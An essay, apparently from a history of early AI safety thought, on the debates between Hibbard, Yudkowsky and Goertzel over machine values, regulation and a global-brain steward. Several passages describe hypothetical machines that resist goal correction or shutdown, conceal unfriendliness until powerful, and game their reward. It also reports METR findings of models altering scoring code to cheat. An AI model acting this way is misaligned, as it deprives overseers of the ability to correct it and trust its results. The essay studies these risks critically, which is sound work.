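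Hibbard wanted his server to be intelligent so that it could do more than connect people. He thought a machine that knew everyone would be a great matchmaker and could answer social questions exactly instead of relying on surveys. He also expected it to invest so well that the stock market would disappear, and he thought people who trusted the same machine would distrust each other less. This last prediction is optimistic, since political opponents have used the same search engines for decades without noticeably liking each other more.

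### Would one server win?

Hibbard expected intelligent servers to become a monopoly. He relied on Metcalfe's law, the rule that a network's value is proportional to the square of its number of users. A server with twice as many users would be worth four times as much in total, and twice as much to each user. He also expected people to form close personal relationships with their servers, so most would use only one. The largest server would then attract new users faster than its rivals until everyone used it.

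The law treats every possible link as equally valuable, but if a server already includes the 200 people I know, another billion strangers add very little for me. Adding people also helps less and less with Hibbard's social questions. A random survey of 1,000 people is accurate to about 3 percentage points and one of a million to about 0.1, which is more precision than most questions need.

OpenAI came closer than anyone in 2001 could have tested to the kind of server he imagined. In its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), it stated that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, which is about 15 per cent of humanity. Suppose its service did link them, and that everyone else knew at least one user. Two users would be two steps apart, a user and a non-user three, and two non-users four. If s is the share of people who use the service, the average distance is at most

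4 − 2s

or about 3.7 when s is 0.15. This is already below the 4.3 that Hibbard's formula gives for today's population with 200 links each. But an assistant that holds a billion separate conversations, and passes nothing from one to another, doesn't shorten the path between any two people. It has the links of Hibbard's server without the effect that he derived from them.

Hibbard's conclusion doesn't require a monopoly. If people divided themselves equally among m servers, and the servers could communicate, the average distance would be about 3 − 1/m, or 2.5 for two servers and 2.8 for five. Machines would still be by far the largest nodes. Competition changes whose values those machines have, and whether people can leave a server whose values they dislike.

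### From links to influence

The most important step in Hibbard's argument is the one from size to influence, and he says little to defend it. Samoylenko and colleagues measure influence over the flow of information by betweenness, the share of shortest paths that pass through a node. Hibbard's server would score extremely high, but so would a telephone exchange that carried every call in the world without changing any of them. A high score therefore doesn't show that a node changes the information it carries.

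A simple model shows what else matters. Suppose people keep revising their opinion on some question, partly by listening to each other. They also give weight h to their own experience, which supports the opinion x₀, and weight w to a machine whose opinion m never changes. Their average opinion eventually settles at

(h × x₀ + w × m) / (h + w)

If people give their own experience nine times as much weight as the machine, the machine accounts for a tenth of the final opinion. If they have no experience of the question, h is zero and they eventually adopt the machine's opinion completely, however little they trust it, though it takes longer if they trust it less.

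In this result, the machine's influence depends on how much people trust it compared with what they can check for themselves, and on whether their views ever affect it. The number of links matters only in that the machine has to reach everyone. Hibbard's conclusion is therefore plausible for remote or technical questions, but much less plausible for things people can check themselves, such as whether the local buses run on time. The small effect of reordered posts in the experiment on X is consistent with this.

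### The warning about selfish values

Hibbard used "emotional values" to mean whatever a brain treats as reward or punishment when it learns. Human values mostly promote a person's own interests and those of close relatives, though feelings such as guilt and gratitude support cooperation. He thought societies work better when many people, rather than a small group, shape their common values. If the global brain were only an extension of human society, existing liberal democracies might already be near the limit of its development.

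Large machines would change this, and Hibbard thought people were right to fear so much power. He also saw an opportunity, because designers could give the machines values that promoted human happiness and leave out selfish ones. He and Yudkowsky later disputed whether anyone could instil such values reliably. Giving designers this choice is also hard to reconcile with Hibbard's preference for decentralised societies, because even if the machine helped everybody pursue their own interests, the few people who designed it would have decided what counted as helping.

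Hibbard warned that corporations and governments would have motives to build machines with selfish values, and that this would be "very dangerous to humanity". He didn't distinguish between a machine that might promote its own interests and one that might faithfully promote its owner's. A company that wants to make money has an obvious motive to build the second kind, but a machine that put its own survival first would be a problem for the company too. The second kind also wouldn't have to be conscious, and could be a search engine that favours whoever pays its owner.

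Hibbard's remedy was public education, which he considered a natural role for the Global Brain Group. His slide *Education Role for Global Brain Group* lists two tasks for the group: helping people understand that a global brain can be good, and explaining the danger of self-interested machines. The workshop's organisers had asked how to avoid "scare stories", so they may have preferred the first task.

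Education might well have helped, but Hibbard doesn't explain how informed citizens would stop a company or a state. Citizens could refuse to use a selfish server only if they could recognise one, which is difficult when its owner keeps the design secret. They would also need an alternative, and he expected the market to leave them with a single server. On his assumptions, the public would have to learn about the danger before the market settled on that server, and would probably need laws as well as education.

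## What a friendly machine should value: Hibbard and Yudkowsky

Hibbard warned about selfish machines without explaining how designers could give a machine better values, but he had proposed in a magazine column earlier in 2001 that a machine should get its rewards from human happiness. Less than three weeks before the Brussels workshop, Yudkowsky published a much longer proposal, in which a machine would treat its goals as guesses about what its designers meant. The two men argued about these ideas by email until 2006.

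### The Extropians and SL4 lists

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued mostly on SL4, a mailing list on the Singularity and Friendly AI active from about 2000. The older Extropians list covered future technology more broadly. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) calls it the birthplace of today's transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of human biology with technology, and counts Yudkowsky among its most influential members.

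Goertzel, a co-founder of the Global Brain Group, also wrote to SL4. In October 2000 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he and Goertzel had been trading comments on SL4 about Friendly AI. Goertzel had read a draft of Yudkowsky's AI design, and Yudkowsky was waiting to read about Goertzel's system, Webmind. Hibbard is the other clear link between the Global Brain Group and SL4, since he spoke at the Brussels workshop and was arguing with Yudkowsky on SL4 by December 2002.

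The archives therefore show an overlap of at least two people. There may have been more, but the Global Brain Group's mailing list was closed and no roster of its members has turned up. There is also no known evidence that Yudkowsky attended the Brussels workshop.

### Happiness as the reward

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) began by rejecting rules such as the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws, which forbade robots to harm people and required them to obey orders. Hibbard thought such laws would always be ambiguous, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He preferred to design the machine's values.

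His method was reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries different actions and learns to repeat those that bring rewards. The design had three parts:

1. Engineers train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. They build the finished recogniser into a more intelligent machine, which gets a reward when people are happy and a penalty when they are unhappy.
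3. The more intelligent machine learns to predict people's future happiness, and these predictions also serve as rewards. It could do the same with measures such as health and wealth.

The third part matters because a machine that cared only about immediate smiles would have no reason to vaccinate a crying child.

Hibbard saw that maximising a simple total or average of happiness could go badly wrong. Suppose three people have happiness levels of 8, 7 and 3, an average of 6. Killing the unhappiest person would raise the average to 7.5, so a machine that maximises the average would have an incentive to do so. He wanted the machine to care for people as a mother cares for her children, valuing each one and giving the most attention to those who need it most.

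Hibbard's more exact remedy, suggested in 2006, was to keep counting dead people at the lowest possible level of happiness. If that level is 0, the death in this example lowers the average to 5. He also wanted unhappiness to weigh more than happiness. These changes remove the reason to kill, but the machine could still raise the average from 6 to 7.6 by creating two people with a happiness of 10 each, without helping the person at 3.

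In the column, Hibbard also says that giving machines any values in their own interest would be very dangerous, because people could not follow their reasoning well enough to notice a conflict. He thinks a machine should not even want human company, though it could be rewarded when people wanted its company. This precaution is sensible but achieves less than he hoped. A machine that cares only about human happiness still has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't make anyone happy once it is off. If it is rewarded when people want its company, it also has a reason to make itself hard to give up.

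### Goals as guesses

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) was more concerned with what would happen if the designers made a mistake. He assumed that a machine might become far more intelligent than people, so its safety could not depend on it being stupid, misinformed or locked up. Goertzel supplied a quotation for the opening pages, calling the work the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

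Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with imaginary conversations in which a programmer tells a machine to love its mommy and daddy. In one, the machine decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer and refuses to let him correct its goal, because with a different goal it would make fewer copies. In another, the programmer has set the machine's highest goal as his own satisfaction with its goals, so it plans to rewire his brain until he is completely satisfied. In the last, the machine remembers that it has misunderstood goals before and asks what he meant.

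The machine refuses because it judges the change by its present goals. Suppose it has three goals, G1, G2 and G3, and is certain that they are right. It can expect its future self to pursue all three if it stops the programmers from removing G3, but only G1 and G2 if it lets them.

Yudkowsky's remedy was to make the goals uncertain, which he called external reference semantics. He compared three ways in which a machine might represent its aim:

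- It might aim at whatever its memory holds under the label "friendliness". It could then succeed by replacing the contents with something easier.
- It might aim at a fixed description, such as fulfilling requests and respecting people's wishes. It would have no reason to tamper with the description, but it would also resist corrections from its programmers.
- It might aim at something outside itself that the description captures only imperfectly. It would then have a reason to accept corrections, because they are evidence about what it is trying to achieve.

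He gave an example of how the evidence would work. A machine is 90 per cent sure that an action is friendly. It expects its programmers to be nearly always right when they comment, and to comment more often on unfriendly actions. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, it expects the following:

| What the programmers say | Worlds where the action is friendly | Worlds where it is unfriendly | Probability that it is friendly |
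|---|---|---|---|
| "Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "Unfriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

A single statement from the programmers is enough to overturn the machine's initial opinion of an action. Even their silence counts slightly in the action's favour, because they would probably have objected if it were unfriendly.

Uncertainty about its goals also gives the machine a reason to ask its programmers. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a machine has a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly if it asks them and a 50 per cent chance if it doesn't. If a correct choice is worth 100 units and asking subtracts 1, the expected value is 89 units if the machine asks and 50 if it guesses. A machine that was certain of its goals would expect to lose 1 unit by asking and gain nothing.

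But this reason lasts only while the machine thinks the programmers know something it doesn't. If it became 99 per cent sure of the answer and still thought they were right only 90 per cent of the time, their disagreement would not be enough to change its mind.

### What would survive self-modification?

Yudkowsky wanted the machine to remain friendly even if it rewrote all its own code, including the part that handled its goals. He therefore proposed that it learn the reasons behind its programmers' judgements, so that it could correct a judgement based on a factual mistake. It would also treat its whole design as an attempt to carry out an intention.

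Yudkowsky compared this to correcting a typo. Someone who means to type "friendly" and gets "frqendly" restores the intended word rather than concluding that the new one must be better. Similarly, the machine would treat a bug, damaged memory or a badly designed goal system as an error that had kept the result from matching its designers' intention. On SL4 in June 2002, he reduced the idea to one instruction: "Be the AI that the best possible programmer would have built."

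This was meant to guarantee that the machine would neither keep a faulty goal permanently nor replace it with an easy one. Yudkowsky hoped that different teams would end up with the same Friendly AI, because each machine would correct its own team's errors. But he had no mathematical proof, and he listed several ways the design could fail.

One problem is that the programmers have to tell the machine that what they tell it is reliable, which is circular. If the machine learned enough about human nature to see a 0.2 per cent chance that its programmers were badly deluded, nothing they said could raise its confidence above 99.8 per cent. If it caught them in a lie about something basic, it might have to discard nearly everything they had taught it.

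Yudkowsky also warned that probabilities alone would not make a machine safe. If a typed message can change what the machine counts as good, the machine might treat the message itself as the goal and send itself approving messages. The calculation in the table avoids this only because it assumes the machine already understands the message as evidence of what a person thinks. Yudkowsky explained what understanding a safe machine would need much better than he explained how to produce it.

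He considered what people could do if the design failed anyway. A machine that had stopped being friendly would probably hide this until it was powerful enough to win. He therefore suggested a "flight recorder" that would store every input so that people could reconstruct any past state of the machine. Even if the machine later hid its intentions perfectly, the record would still contain the moment it decided to hide them. He thought only very rich projects could afford this, and that others should at least keep a readable log of the machine's thoughts.

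### The argument over regulation

Yudkowsky did not want governments to enforce his design. He expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to understand the problem. He thought politicians would prefer rules that sounded absolute, such as unbreakable prohibitions, and might ban the flexibility that let a machine accept corrections. He also doubted that a court could check whether programmers had been honest with themselves when they taught the machine. He compared such a law to one requiring well-organised code, which people who didn't understand the idea could only appear to obey.

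In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) called this a fundamental error. The SIAI, or Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was the non-profit that published Yudkowsky's work. Hibbard argued that the most powerful machines would run on computers costing $5 billion, not on the $5,000 computers on researchers' desks. The companies and governments that owned these machines would choose profit or power as the machines' values. He wanted a strong public movement and a government agency to monitor AI development.

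Hibbard also complained that the institute's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so a company could define them to suit itself. Similarly, a machine could work out the definition of friendliness only by studying most of humanity in detail, which would require superintelligence. Until then, the programmers would decide what to reward.

Yudkowsky replied by challenging Hibbard to name one specific rule that a government could enforce and that would make a safe outcome more likely. He said no supporter of regulation had yet met this challenge. Hibbard answered that he was relying on the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation. He later drafted a regulation at the institute's request.

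By the end of May 2003, Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about democracy. Yudkowsky wrote that democracy "does not confer infallibility" and that Congress could not understand how little it knew. He added that if he believed in regulation, he would prohibit Hibbard's design. Hibbard said that people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the Singularity Institute. He thought banning his design would make AI safe only by preventing it from being intelligent.

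Hibbard was right that ownership matters. Companies now train the most capable systems on computers worth billions of dollars, and the researchers' good intentions matter less if their employers can overrule them. But his own proposal had the loophole he found in Yudkowsky's, because a company that trained the happiness recogniser would choose the examples and could teach it to treat customer satisfaction as happiness. Yudkowsky was right that inspectors would find a machine's motives hard to verify, but this is also a reason to doubt a company's promise that it has got those motives right.

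Hibbard continued to press the political point in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), where he called for a broad movement to regulate the motives of machines. He feared that without such regulation, machines would reverse a long trend towards social equality. By then Yudkowsky had a newer theory, collective volition, under which a machine would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard agreed that this removed the undefined words, but said that it still neglected politics before the Singularity. In May 2006 he asked Yudkowsky whether the institute intended to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react, and if not, who would enforce its design.

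### Mannequins and smiling faces

The technical dispute had started by December 2002, when Yudkowsky insisted that a design had to remain stable under full self-modification. Hibbard suspected that Yudkowsky was imagining a crude learner that had no model of the world and could not connect its actions with their distant results.

In May 2003 Yudkowsky argued that a machine rewarded for happy faces, voices and body language could get the reward by drugging everybody, or by replacing people with quintillions of tiny mannequins. He added that such a machine would seem to work perfectly until it had the power to do this.

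Hibbard answered that intelligence required a model of the world. A baby loves its mother because of simple rewards such as warmth, milk and smiles, but as its mind develops, it connects these to a rich understanding of her as a person. A truly intelligent machine would likewise connect human happiness with family, freedom, friends and useful work. Hibbard said that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but that it had never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

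The recording is a good example, but it supports Yudkowsky at least as much. Hibbard would refuse it because he cares about his wife and not just the sound, so the sound is a poor description of what he values. His design rewarded the machine for the equivalent of the sound and relied on learning to supply the rest. Learning does supply the rest in most people, who also have other inherited motives, but some people pursue a drug at the expense of everyone they love.

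The best-known version came in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter on AI and global risk. He quoted the 2001 column and asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He also told a story about a neural network that the US Army had supposedly trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. Learning systems do make this kind of mistake, though the story itself may be apocryphal.

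Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using networks like the Army's. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser better than any human, and that no human would mistake a molecular picture for a person. He also pointed out that he had already replaced the fixed recogniser in 2004 with one that kept learning. In the newer design, one part of the machine would learn to recognise people and their happiness. It would receive rewards when the people it already recognised agreed with it. Another part would learn how to act, using the first part's judgements as rewards.

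### An example in numbers

The objection does not require a stupid recogniser. Suppose one scores happiness from 0 to 10, and the machine chooses the action with the highest expected score:

| Action | Actual happiness | Recogniser's score |
|---|---|---|
| Help people find friends and useful work | 8 | 8 |
| Keep people entertained all day | 6 | 7 |
| Replace people with smiling mannequins | 0 | 9.5 |

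While only the first two actions are possible, the machine does what its designers intended, and they find no error larger than one point when they test it. Once it can make mannequins, it makes them instead.

Hibbard's reply amounts to saying that a superhuman recogniser would give the mannequins 0. It might, but the machine will search through many strange actions and choose whichever scores highest. Suppose it considers n of them, and each has a probability q of being a bad action that scores higher than the intended one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

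1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is one in a thousand, this probability is about 10 per cent for 100 actions, 63 per cent for 1,000 and over 99 per cent for 5,000. If q is one in a million, it is 0.1 per cent for 1,000 actions. A machine that is better at finding plans therefore also needs a better recogniser. The calculation does not show that the recogniser must improve too slowly, which Yudkowsky tended to assume.

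### Knowing what people mean

Yudkowsky's best argument came in their exchange of 15 June 2006. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley from a smiling human, but said that this wasn't the issue. Designers might give a machine 15 labelled examples: three human smiles, marked as good, and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars, marked as bad. The machine might then have to label 18 new things, including two human smiles, three tiny smileys and several galaxies. "Human smiles are good" and "smile shapes are good" both fit the original examples. Those examples are also logically consistent with all 2¹⁸ (262,144) possible ways of labelling the new things.

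A learner chooses among these rules according to its bias toward some over others, and its designers need that bias to match their own. More computing power doesn't ensure this. Yudkowsky wrote that a neural network the size of a planet would have failed the tank test in the same way.

Hibbard answered that people face the same problem, yet nearly all of them agree on what is and isn't a human being. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. He accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" described the task better than "recognise".

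But the machine also has to recognise agreement, and Yudkowsky pointed out that it might fill space with tiny speakers saying "Yes! Good job!" instead of tiny faces. The 2004 design has a further weakness, because the people the machine already recognises help decide whom it recognises next. Continued learning can correct mistakes that a fixed recogniser would keep, but it can also make a mistake permanent. If the machine recognised 100 real people and wrongly admitted 200 obedient dolls, the dolls would have a majority in later decisions and could prevent the mistake from being corrected.

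Hibbard also said that reinforcement learning was a general type of problem, not a particular algorithm, so the failure of one algorithm could not refute his proposal. He counted evolution and even science as examples. This is a fair defence against the tank story, but it also weakens his case. A category that broad includes both dangerous and safe learners, so we can predict little about how a machine will behave from knowing that it belongs to the category.

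Both men had revised their earlier views by then. Hibbard no longer supported the fixed recogniser and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 column, though he still wasn't sure it would inevitably fail. He doubted anyone could prove a machine would stay friendly for ever, and thought "more likely" was about the best anyone could do. Yudkowsky could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, apart from a standard result about the value of information, though he thought many of its criticisms of other methods still held.

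Hibbard's position on smileys looks better today, because language models trained on human writing can explain why a picture of a smile is not a happy person. But understanding what people want doesn't make a machine do it, and recent evidence on this point favours Yudkowsky.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, described clear examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Some models, including OpenAI's o3, got high scores on programming tasks by cheating, for instance by changing the code that scored them or finding the answer it used to check their work. When asked, the models could still tell that this was not what the user wanted.

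METR's researchers caught this cheating, which involved test tasks rather than human happiness. It is still a real case of the problem in the table of actions, where getting the highest score does not produce the intended result.

### Making people easier to please

Hibbard (2012) eventually accepted a different objection. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, he wrote that his machine would maximise its reward by changing people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the argument about smiling faces was wrong, but said his admission made it moot.

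Even a perfect recogniser would not fix this error. Suppose the machine alters people's brains so that they are delighted with whatever happens. Their happiness is then really 10, and the recogniser correctly scores it as 10, but most people would be horrified by the plan if they heard about it beforehand. Yudkowsky's imaginary machine of 2001 made much the same proposal when it offered to rewire its programmer's brain.

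Hibbard had by then turned to model-based utility functions. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. In his approach, the machine first infers a model of the world from its observations, then calculates utility from the state of that model instead of from the signals it receives. A machine that covered its cameras with pictures of happy people would gain no utility if its model still represented the real people as miserable.

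This is close to Yudkowsky's idea that a goal should refer to something outside the machine. It deals with false signals, but it does not rule out changing people to make them happy, because their happiness would still be a fact about the world. To prevent this, the machine has to judge a plan by the values people have before it acts. It then also needs some way to let those values develop, as they did when most societies came to reject slavery.

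The designers also have to tell the machine which part of its model represents a person. This is Yudkowsky's classification problem again, and it is harder if nobody can read the model. According to Mindplex, Yudkowsky told an online reunion of Extropians in January 2026 that he now regarded Friendly AI as a failed project, because today's language models are black boxes that people cannot inspect. The Mindplex writer, who supports rapid AI development, replied that people are black boxes to each other too. That is true, but people can guess a good deal about a stranger because humans have similar bodies, a common history and most of the same basic motives. They have no such reason to trust their guesses about a machine.

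## Goertzel's plan to put an AI inside the global brain

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about the values of a single machine, whereas Goertzel planned to put such a machine inside the network to organise the Internet's intelligence. In 2004 he proposed that people and AI together act as a "steward" and decide how far machines could safely improve themselves.

### Organising the web on purpose

Heylighen hoped that a web with the right learning rules would organise itself. Goertzel, in *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, also expected a mind to emerge from the web, but he thought somebody had to design the parts and how they worked together. He thought that adding clever software agents would not be enough, just as joining pieces of cortex at random would not produce a working brain. The two men differed only in degree, since Heylighen and Bollen had also designed rules, but those rules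 just adjusted the links between pages, while Goertzel wanted software that could think.

Goertzel based the design on his own theory of mind, the psynet model, which treats a mind as a set of patterns that could exist in a network of computers as well as in a brain. He compared it to a community of magicians who cast spells that turn magicians into other magicians. The magicians stand for many small programs that keep creating and changing one another, and lasting patterns in their activity form the system's memories and thoughts. He conceded that nobody had confirmed the model in any specific way, but said it was consistent with everything known about the mind. A theory this general could fit almost anything, so the real test was whether he could build a working system from it.

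Heylighen dates the proposal to 1996, when Goertzel called it the "WorldWideBrain". Each web page would carry a small program and act roughly like a cluster of nerve cells, with links connecting the clusters. The main attraction was computing power, since Goertzel thought the best computers of the time were far weaker than a chicken's brain. In *Webmind's Digital Environment*, Goertzel and Goertzel write that he had first imagined a biological computer that grew its own memory, and then looked at supercomputers, which existed but were hard to access.

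A purpose-built machine would also go out of date. In an example from Goertzel, engineers start building an AI computer from 100,000 of the best chips in 1996, and finish three years later. If chips double in speed every 18 months, then t years after the start the machine is worth

100,000 / 2^(t / 1.5)

of the newest chips. That is 25,000 when it opens in 1999, and about 6,250 by 2002. The web avoids this problem because its users keep replacing their own computers.

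But the web is slow. A message between two home computers may take a tenth of a second, about a million times longer than a processor takes to fetch a number from its own memory. Such a network suits work that splits into independent pieces, but a mind whose parts constantly change one another is harder to split. Companies train today's largest AI models in data centres with very fast internal connections, even though the chips will soon be outdated.

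Goertzel also relied on deliberate design to answer Peter Russell, who had asked on the Global Brain Group's mailing list whether the global brain would be sane or insane. Russell feared that a self-centred civilisation would produce a sick brain, and compared humanity to a cancer. Goertzel replied that a global brain would be sane if its parts understood one another. He considered this an engineering problem, because people could repair faults in the software as they noticed them, which they can hardly do with a human brain. He recognised that the most profitable design might not be the sanest. His definition of sanity is also too weak, because the parts of a system can understand one another perfectly while cooperating on something terrible.

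### Webmind as the cortex

Goertzel tried to build the system through a start-up that began in 1997 as Intelligenesis and was later renamed Webmind. *WebMind* described the product to business customers as a Java program that analysed text and numbers together and developed a "digital intuition" for answering questions about them. Goertzel gave the software a much larger role at the Brussels workshop, in a talk titled "The Webmind AI Engine as the Cortex of the Global Brain". The abstract is on the website of the Global Brain Institute, the group's successor.

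The plan divided the work between people and two pieces of software:

- People would supply the knowledge by writing web pages, asking questions and doing their ordinary work online.
- The AI Engine would find patterns in this material and use them to make new links, write new pages and guide other activity on the network.
- Webworld, a sister system, would let the AI Engine run on huge numbers of computers through peer-to-peer computing, in which machines share work directly with one another.

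Goertzel (2001), in *Creating Internet Intelligence*, presented the AI Engine and Webworld as seeds from which an intelligent Internet could grow. At first the AI would be separate from people, who would reach it through screens or virtual reality headsets. Later they would merge with it, perhaps by connecting their brains to computers or just by living more of their lives online. He also wanted the engine to rewrite its own code with help from a supercompiler, a program that makes other programs more efficient. His plan therefore combined the global brain with Good's self-improving machine.

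The word "cortex" fits badly with Heylighen's assurance that everybody would control the global brain. An animal's cortex directs much of what the animal does, and the muscle cells have no control over it. A year after Heylighen's FAQ called fears of replacement groundless, Goertzel's *Creating Internet Intelligence* predicted that the global brain would make the human race in its present form obsolete.

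The company ran out of money and closed in 2001, before anyone could find out whether the plan would work. Goertzel (2001) wrote in *The Webmind AI Engine* that his team had by then produced a detailed design and written much of the code. He went on to a new design called Novamente, and later to OpenCog, an open-source project.

### Joy, growth and choice

Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, asked what values a very powerful AI should have. He used "Transcension" for any technological change that fundamentally alters life and mind, whether or not it happens as fast as a Singularity. He arrived at his answer in three steps:

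1. The AI should maximise happiness. This is not enough on its own, because the happiest universe might be a single endless wave of pleasure with no thinking beings in it.
2. It should also maximise growth, by which he meant the amount and complexity of pattern in the universe. This rules out endless, unchanging pleasure, but the AI could still painlessly replace people with happier and more productive minds.
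3. It should also maximise choice, so that people can refuse such an offer and even choose to be unhappy.

He called the result Voluntary Joyous Growth. The three values can conflict, so an AI would have to decide how much each one counts. Suppose it scores two plans from 0 to 10 on each value:

| Plan | Joy | Growth | Choice | Total if choice counts once | Total if choice counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
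| Leave people as they are | 5 | 3 | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Replace them with happier minds | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 | 22 |

In this example, people survive only if choice has more than about 1.4 times the weight of each of the other values. Even that weight may not protect them for long, because growth has no obvious upper limit. If replacing people scored 90 for growth instead of 9, choice would need more than 13 times the weight of each other value.

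Goertzel accepted that choice was not an absolute rule. When two beings want incompatible things, he thought the AI should side with the one whose choice leads to more joy and growth. A superhuman mind would presumably win many of these disputes with people. He considered a version that put choice first, but worried that everyone might then retreat into private video games forever.

Goertzel chose such abstract values because an AI that rewrites itself many times might lose its original goals, and he suspected that a general principle would survive better than a specific rule such as "don't kill humans". He also doubted that Yudkowsky's ideal of humaneness, the qualities that people wish they had, would survive. He thought joy, growth and choice were "attractors", patterns that tend to arise in many complex systems, so a changing mind would be more likely to keep them. He admitted this was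 only a strong feeling, and hoped to test it on simple programs that modify themselves.

But Goertzel expected joy, growth and choice to acquire new meanings as the AI developed, so the AI might stay committed to "joy" while completely changing what counted as joy. Yudkowsky had feared much the same from Hibbard's machine. A specific rule is harder to reinterpret in this way, though the AI may be more likely to lose it.

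### A steward made of people and AI

Goertzel preferred to let an AI with these values improve itself, an option he nicknamed "AI Buddha". If research showed that this was too dangerous, he proposed instead an "AI Big Brother" that would keep the peace and prevent anyone from building dangerous technology. He thought a global brain might do well in this second role. He called such a global brain a mindplex, meaning a mind in which people and AI systems take part but which is more intelligent and aware than any of them.

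The plan in the essay by Goertzel runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers experiment with AI below the human level, as quickly and carefully as they can, to learn what happens to its goals when it modifies itself.
2. They explain their findings to the public, so that as many informed people as possible can judge the risks.
3. If the risks seem acceptable compared with other dangers, they build self-improving AI as fast as possible and teach it their values.
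4. If the risks seem too great, they build a steward instead. It is somewhat more intelligent than people, but its goals are to keep itself and humanity much as they are.
5. The steward gathers thoughts from people all over the world, combines them into new ideas and sends those ideas back. People react, and it gathers their reactions too.
6. It stops people from developing technologies that could destroy humanity, but otherwise leaves them free.
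7. It studies more advanced AI slowly, together with selected scientists. Its built-in code forbids any move towards a Transcension unless both the steward and the vast majority of people agree.

The plan is meant to be safer than having one team design a Friendly AI. The steward would not rewrite itself, so its makers would not have to work out how to keep its goals stable through rewrites. It would draw on the judgement of billions of people and give them time to find mistakes before taking a step they could not reverse.

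The plan requires a steward that is powerful enough to police the world and still obeys its built-in rules. Goertzel imagined it analysing massive amounts of surveillance data, perhaps scanning people's brains for dangerous plans, and in extreme cases altering the brains of rebellious AI researchers. A small error in the goals of such a machine could cause enormous harm, even if it never changes its own code.

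The steward also needs a fair way to combine what people think. Suppose three equally large groups rank three policies:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If two-thirds of people prefer policy A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, every policy loses to another, so the result depends on the method the designers chose. Goertzel had raised this problem himself against Yudkowsky's idea of humaneness, pointing out that different ways of adding up people's wishes might give different answers.

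Even a large majority in favour of a Transcension might not mean much. The steward would be sending ideas to the people whose agreement it needed, and none of them would have experience of a Transcension to judge those ideas by. As in the earlier model of a machine's influence on opinion, people might gradually come to agree with the steward, whatever its view.

Finally, somebody has to build the steward, and Goertzel thought the most likely builder was a power bloc pursuing its own interests. He saw two ways to avoid this. The world's politics would have to become more rational, or a small group with good intentions would have to build the steward first. He hoped the steward would make politics more rational, but it could only do so after it was built, so his proposal still requires people to trust one small team, at least at the beginning.

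Goertzel thought more people would support a Transcension if they could go on living as they do now, but he doubted that anyone could guarantee this. Without that guarantee, he could lie to people, go ahead against their will, or try to persuade them that the rewards were worth the risk, and he chose to persuade them.

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) proposed a more practical way to connect AI with the global brain. They doubted that anyone could guarantee the friendliness of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's, so they looked for ways to improve the odds. They suggested that an AI could learn ethics from many people at once, for example by controlling characters in online virtual worlds, and that people could stay closely involved whenever it modified itself. They also preferred open development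 because it lets outsiders find flaws, although they recognised that terrorists could copy the code.

Goertzel and Pitt wanted people to work out the AI's values themselves, whereas Yudkowsky's collective volition would leave this to a program. They suggested that people with opposing views explore possible futures together in detail, a method used in South Africa to help end apartheid peacefully. The aim was a new position in which each side could recognise enough of its own views, rather than an average of everyone's opinions. They admitted that the Internet was a bad place for this, because it sorted people into like-minded groups and encouraged very short messages. They suggested that an AI could moderate the discussions, but it would then be influencing the values it was supposed to learn.

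Goertzel and Pitt still did not share Heylighen's view that building AGI was a side issue. They expected self-improving AI to become far more intelligent than any system in which people played a significant part. If they were right, people would have to influence the system early, and that influence would have to last after they no longer contributed much to its intelligence.

### The Singularity Institute's objections

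In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel debated these questions with Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute. Goertzel was particularly annoyed by what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that an advanced AI built without a rigorous theory of friendliness would almost certainly kill everyone. He recalled that Anna Salamon of the institute had told his students this in 2010. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would have practically no chance of being friendly.

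Goertzel answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AI a friendly-looking set of goals and a roughly human-like design, raise it with care and make it part of society. Muehlhauser conceded that the institute had never published a clear, formal argument for the Scary Idea. He promised to work through the idea and write such an argument for whatever he still believed afterward.

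Goertzel was right that random minds are irrelevant, and the institute should have had a better argument for such an alarming claim. But goals that look friendly can still be dangerous, as Hibbard's goal of human happiness had shown.

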